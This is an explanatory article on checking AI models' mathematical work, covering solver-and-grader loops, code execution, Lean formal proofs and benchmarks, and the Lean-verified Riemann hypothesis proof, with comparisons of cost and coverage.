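Dang and colleagues point out that a grader can't tell how serious a gap is without knowing how to fill it, and the model may not be able to solve the problem at all. Mahdavi and colleagues described the same difficulty for partial marks.

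Marks on unfinished proofs are therefore an unreliable guide for the solver. A good new idea can lower the mark because it reveals difficulties that the previous attempt never reached. A polished proof built on a false claim can get 6 out of 7 if the grader mistakes the claim for a small slip. A solver that follows the marks will abandon the good idea and keep polishing the bad proof.

Dang and colleagues use the marks only to break ties and to stop after three perfect scores. When the solver is stuck, the model picks up to three unproved claims that its best attempts depend on. Fresh copies of the model, which are given neither the original problem nor the failed proofs, then try to prove each claim and, separately, its negation. If the grader accepts a proof of one and not the other, the next round of solvers gets the result. If it accepts both or neither, the claim stays unresolved. One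 solver in each round starts over without this material.

In one geometry problem, for example, the model picked out the claim that the points L, U and V lie on one line. Its proof of this showed that three lines the problem treated separately were the same line, which made the rest of the problem much easier.

Trying to prove a statement's negation matters because models tend to repair a failed proof rather than question the statement. Dekoninck and colleagues tested an ordinary critique-and-revise loop on false statements from MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark. Under the scoring rules at the time, a model would have earned full marks for admitting that it couldn't prove the statement. Two rounds of criticism raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 13.8% to 34.8% and GLM 5.1's from 12.1% to 12.5%.

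#### How much the extra steps help

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full method scored 55% on the advanced IMO-ProofBench problems. Without the step that tests claims separately, it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as many tokens on each problem as the full method had needed on its hardest one. Ten runs with a smaller Gemini model suggest that scores vary by about 5 points from run to run, so chance is unlikely to explain the 21-point difference.

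The evidence that the failed proofs themselves mislead the model is weaker. Dang and colleagues had the model try to settle 73 claims with and without the earlier proof attempts in view. It settled 30 without them and 25 with them. Dang and colleagues emphasize that the model failed to settle 20 of those 30 when it could see the attempts. But it must also have settled 15 claims only when it could see them. If the attempts made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur by chance about half the time.

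The most accurate grader may not be the best one for a loop. Dang and colleagues compared their strict grader with IMO-ProofBench's automatic grader, counting a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass.

| Grader | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Right category out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Strict grader, shown three of the loop's own attempts | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
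| Automatic grader with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

The strict grader agreed least with the experts' marks, but it worked better in the loop than the version that was shown three attempts. A false approval can end the search with a wrong proof, while a false rejection only adds another round, which may improve the proof.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method scored 87.6% under the automatic grader and cost about $9 per problem. Dang and colleagues estimate that Huang and Yang's loop costs about $372 per problem. Newer models need such loops less on olympiad problems. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA olympiad.

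This kind of loop still can't catch an error that the model makes both when solving and when grading. Using a different model or a panel of models as the grader would reduce these shared errors but not eliminate them.

### Calculators and code

A model can check its arithmetic by writing the calculation as code for a computer to run, because the program doesn't repeat the model's arithmetic mistakes. The model then compares the output with its own answer or uses the output instead.

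Weng and colleagues also tested PAL, a method of the second kind. On GSM8K, code raised the weaker model's score from 13.8% to 31.8%, while a majority vote raised it to 23.4%. The stronger model scored 72.0% with code and 78.0% with the vote. This is likely because the weaker model made more arithmetic mistakes, which code prevents, while more of the stronger model's mistakes were occasional slips in reasoning, which a vote can correct.

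Running code doesn't show whether the model set the problem up correctly. *Foundation of Intelligence* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. The correct calculation is 12 / 60 × 50 = 10. If the model doesn't convert hours to minutes and writes 12 × 50, the program runs without an error and returns 600. A person would notice that $600 is too much for 50 minutes of babysitting, but many set-up errors give plausible results.

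A program is a more independent check when it uses a different method from the original solution. One such program corrected the DeepSeek model's count of the numbers around a circle, but it would have repeated the error if the model had written its mistaken restriction into the code.

Searching through cases can also disprove a general claim. A program would almost immediately find the ring of four bulbs that disproves the false statement about Lights Out. But no finite search can prove a claim about every possible network, and some finite searches are too large to run. One MathArena problem is to find the largest possible number of holes in a shape made of *n* squares, as a share of *n*, as *n* grows without limit. The number of shapes grows too fast for brute force to work, but every model attempt found the answer, 1/3, by reasoning.

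Limits on how often a model can run code affect the results too. Dekoninck and colleagues at first allowed 20 tool calls on each problem from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Increasing the limit to 200 raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%.

### Formal proof in Lean

With formal proof, a computer checks the whole argument as well as the calculations. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof in Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed.

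If the kernel rejects a step, the model can revise it and try again, as in a solver-and-grader loop. Unlike the grader, the kernel doesn't overlook gaps or accept a step because it is written convincingly, so its false approval rate should be zero unless the software has a bug. A failed attempt is weak evidence against a theorem, because the model may have a correct argument that it can't express in Lean.

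#### How often models succeed

ArXivLean, MathArena's benchmark for formal proofs, takes theorems from recent research papers. A model gets each theorem in ordinary language and in Lean, and must write a proof that Lean accepts. It can run Lean as often as needed while working. Another tool, Comparator, confirms that the model has not changed the theorem's meaning.

Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of the 53 theorems in the September 2026 edition of MathArena's Lean benchmark, compared with 39.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 35.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sol scored highest on the other two MathArena benchmarks, which don't require Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus did better on the Lean benchmark because it is better at coding. However, the margins of error for Opus and Sol overlap because there are so few theorems.

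These rates don't apply to research mathematics as a whole. GPT-6 Astra selected the theorems and translated them into Lean, and a researcher experienced in Lean then compared each formal statement with the paper's claim. The researcher also kept only theorems whose proofs could reasonably be written in Lean. Without that filter, models score close to zero. About half of the theorems are in combinatorics, the study of counting and finite structures.

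Two theorems from the March edition show the range of difficulty. One is about a function that satisfies a particular equation. Five AI systems proved it using the same basic strategy, which starts by setting one variable to 1. The other states that every large enough network of a certain symmetric kind, with enough links at each point, has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. No model came close to proving it. The original proof fills nearly all of a 17-page paper and relies on recent results that Mathlib doesn't contain. Writing the proof in Lean was not the main obstacle, because the models couldn't produce a convincing outline even in ordinary language.

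#### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

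People would discover that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only positive numbers with *a* = *b*, it would be true and easy to prove, since 2*aⁿ* = *cⁿ* would make the *n*th root of 2 a fraction, which it isn't. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that it is not Fermat's Last Theorem.

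Formal proofs often cover less than the paper they accompany. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with such code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume Lean had checked the main theorem.

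#### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

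The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after checking four things:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
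- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The statement is only one line long in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had presented a formal version more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.

Using several checkers protects against bugs in any one of them, such as a past bug in Lean's kernel that affected its reliability. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported file that can't execute code, so nothing hidden in the source could interfere.

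*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. One independent checker accepted it in under 28 minutes and another in just over 3 minutes, each using at least 64 processor threads. Two older checkers didn't support one construction in the proof, so they stopped without finding the proof valid or invalid.

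Mathematicians could be confident within a day that the hypothesis was true, without anyone having to understand the argument. At that point, the work of explaining the new ideas in the proof had barely begun.

### Cost, coverage and human work

| Method | Typical cost | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward checking | Eight model calls per hidden number and candidate, in Jiang and colleagues' version | Word problems whose numbers can be recovered from the answer | A misreading that the model repeats |
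| Majority vote | One model call per attempt, often 10 to 40 | Problems with a final answer | A popular wrong answer |
| Solver-and-grader loop | About $9 per olympiad problem for Dang and colleagues, and hundreds of dollars for some others | Proofs in ordinary language | Errors that the model makes in both roles |
| Code | Usually very little, unless the search is large | Calculations and finite sets of cases | A problem set up wrongly |
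| Lean | Over $50 per problem for some systems | Theorems that a model can state and prove in Lean | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |

Lean is becoming easier to use. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. Users asking about a bill or a homework problem are more likely to rely on a vote or on code, and they still have to check that the model has understood the question.

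Sometimes the problem itself is flawed. Dekoninck and colleagues assembled 24 competition problems that the best models couldn't solve. People worked through the problems and their official solutions and found that half were impossible to solve as written. Checking the models' answers would not have revealed this unless someone also examined the problems.

With Lean, people only need to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, that was one line and some well-tested parts of Mathlib. This is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best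 evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because a missing group would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence that no definition covers too many groups by mistake, since that error would make the theorem easier to prove.
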